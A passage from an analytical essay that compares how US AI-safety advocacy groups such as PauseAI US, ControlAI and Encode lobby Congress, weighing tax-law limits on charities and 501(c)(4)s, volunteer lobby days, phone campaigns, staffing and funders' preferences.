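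On either figure, the group would struggle to do the same work as a charity. Spread over the 32 months from April 2024 to November 2026, $2.81 million is about $1.05 million a year, more than any charity under the election can spend on lobbying without owing tax. The lower figure is nearly $790,000 a year, which would fit within the limit only if the charity spent almost $13 million a year in total. The comparison is approximate because the disclosure law and the tax rules define lobbying differently. The 501(c)(4) form probably matters a good deal for this group because it allows a large program of paid lobbying, but a volunteer event would cost a small fraction of that.

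ControlAI's American organization is also a 501(c)(4), according to its job advertisement for a *Policy Advisor/Senior Policy Advisor*. It registered to lobby Congress through its own staff in July 2025 and added an outside firm in March 2026. ControlAI says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and congressional staff since mid-2025 on the risk of extinction and the need for a global ban on superintelligence.

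PauseAI US could not easily copy this approach if its advisors asked lawmakers for bills. One advisor paid $90,000 a year to lobby full time would put it $40,200 over its 2024 lobbying limit, and it would owe about $10,000 a year in tax until it lost its tax exemption. But briefings on extinction risk, and requests for a ban through a treaty that nobody is negotiating, would mostly not count toward the limit, so a charity could have given many of the same briefings.

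ControlAI involves the public by telephone. It supplied the material for *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a page on 5 Calls, a site that gives people a script and their representative's number. The bill, H.R. 9917, would require AI companies to be able to slow down or shut off their models, to report serious safety incidents and to submit systems for testing before release. A charity under the 501(h) election would have to keep its spending on a campaign like this within its grassroots ceiling, but ControlAI would not. The law may therefore make phone campaigns relatively more attractive to 501(c)(4)s and volunteer visits relatively more attractive to charities.

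Encode falls between these groups in scale. Encode AI (2025) reported $50,000 of lobbying for April to June 2025 and named two employees as lobbyists. They worked on the annual defense bill, a proposal to override state AI laws and the Take It Down Act, which deals with sexual imagery posted online. At that rate, Encode would spend $200,000 a year, an amount the election would allow a charity with a $1.25 million budget. The report uses the disclosure law's definitions, so it leaves out state lobbying, including any Encode did for the Illinois AI safety law it says it helped pass. The report also doesn't show whether Encode has made the election, because charities that have made it can choose whether to use the disclosure law's definitions.

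### Strategy, members, skills and funders

Legal form is a poor predictor of how these groups lobby. The Future of Life Institute, a charity, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a 501(c)(4), both hire professional lobbyists. PauseAI US, a charity, chose to bring volunteers to Washington. The Center for AI Policy, which was a 501(c)(4), planned to do the same but closed before its event. Seven or eight groups are too few to measure the law's effect, but they show that neither form requires or prevents a lobby day.

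Strategy explains more than legal form does about which groups run lobby days. In the 2024 appeal, a donor asked what PauseAI US could add to the lobbying that other groups were already doing. The group answered that its lobbying was more "outside game" than theirs and got its authority from grassroots support instead of prestige or expense. It also hoped that its demand for a pause would make other groups' requests look moderate. A group with this strategy needs volunteers in the meeting, because a hired lobbyist making the same request would show a senator much less grassroots support.

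PauseAI US was already planning lobbying events under Manifund's sponsorship, before it took its present legal form. This is fairly good evidence that the lobbying limit did not lead the group to choose this approach.

Americans for Responsible Innovation has also recruited elected officials to speak for it. According to Longterm Wiki, it helped organize a letter in which 260 state lawmakers, split almost evenly between the parties, opposed a federal ban on state AI laws. Congress may pay more attention to a state senator than to a volunteer, so recruiting officials could be the better method for a group that wants to look mainstream. A charity could legally have done the same, within its lobbying limit.

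A group also needs enough supporters in the right places, because a lobby day organized around constituents reaches only the offices that represent its participants. PauseAI US says it has founded more than 50 local groups in 25 states. For the April event, it asked volunteers to apply and planned for each of them to meet all of their own congressional offices, usually two senators and one representative. Participants came from 18 states, so as constituents they could visit at most 36 senators. A paid lobbyist can ask to meet any of the 100 senators and can concentrate on the committee that will decide a bill.

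Policy institutes and small advocacy teams without local groups would have to recruit volunteers from scratch, and a large audience may not be enough. *Cheat Sheet*, a volunteer's notes for meetings with lawmakers, suggests mentioning to staffers that more than 136,000 people have signed the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence. Some signers would surely go to Washington if the institute asked. But signing a statement online takes a minute, and the institute would still need people in each state to turn signers into volunteers who attend training and keep appointments.

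Staff skills support the same conclusion, though they are hard to separate from strategy. Before joining PauseAI US, De Simone worked on state environmental campaigns, where he managed volunteers and canvassers and met with about 60 legislative offices. In its job advertisement, ControlAI doesn't ask for technical AI safety experience and calls a military or national security background a strong plus, which suits a job that involves briefing congressional offices in person. Each group seems to have hired for the method it had already chosen. A shortage of organizers could delay a group that wanted to start holding lobby days, but a group with the Action Fund's surplus could hire an organizer.

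Funders' preferences affect how large lobby days can get more than legal form does. PauseAI US received nothing in the main 2024 grant round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a major AI safety funder that had previously given it several smaller grants. Its emergency appeal then raised roughly $100,000, of which $90,000 came from one person. In a later discussion titled *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, one commenter wrote that the fund had blocked all money for advocacy and for anything that, under a very broad definition, resembled a call for violence. If the commenter is right, the obstacle was the fund's own policy, since foundations may legally give general support to a charity that lobbies.

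The same discussion covers PauseAI's decision to withdraw its endorsement of PauseAI US, which was unrelated to tax law. PauseAI objected to attacks on the character of people who work on AI. Some commenters welcomed the break, while others thought that criticizing people's character was legitimate and that PauseAI was too anxious about offending funders. The split could make it harder for PauseAI US to recruit through the wider movement, which would hurt a group that runs lobby days more than one that relies on hired lobbyists.

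Some large donors to 501(c)(4)s prefer to fund election work. Organizers at Public First Action told Axios that its latest surge in donations came from anger at super PACs that were attacking candidates who favor AI regulation. The law did not stop the group from spending a small part of its $80 million on bringing constituents to Congress.

Volunteers can also lobby without such an organizer. PauseAI's *US Lobby Guide* explains how Americans can arrange meetings with their own congressional offices, and Torchbearer, a community that *Cheat Sheet* recommends, offers training for citizens who want to talk to legislators about extinction risk from AI. Lobbying this way reaches fewer offices at once than a lobby day, but it requires no travel budget and very little staff time.

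Money is a smaller obstacle to a lobby day than these budgets might suggest. The hypothetical day for sixty volunteers would cost $35,000, less than half the lowest salary in ControlAI's advertisement. An individual donor could fund one through a 501(c)(4) or, with a tax deduction, through a charity that had room under its lobbying limit. The donor would first have to find a willing group with volunteers to bring.
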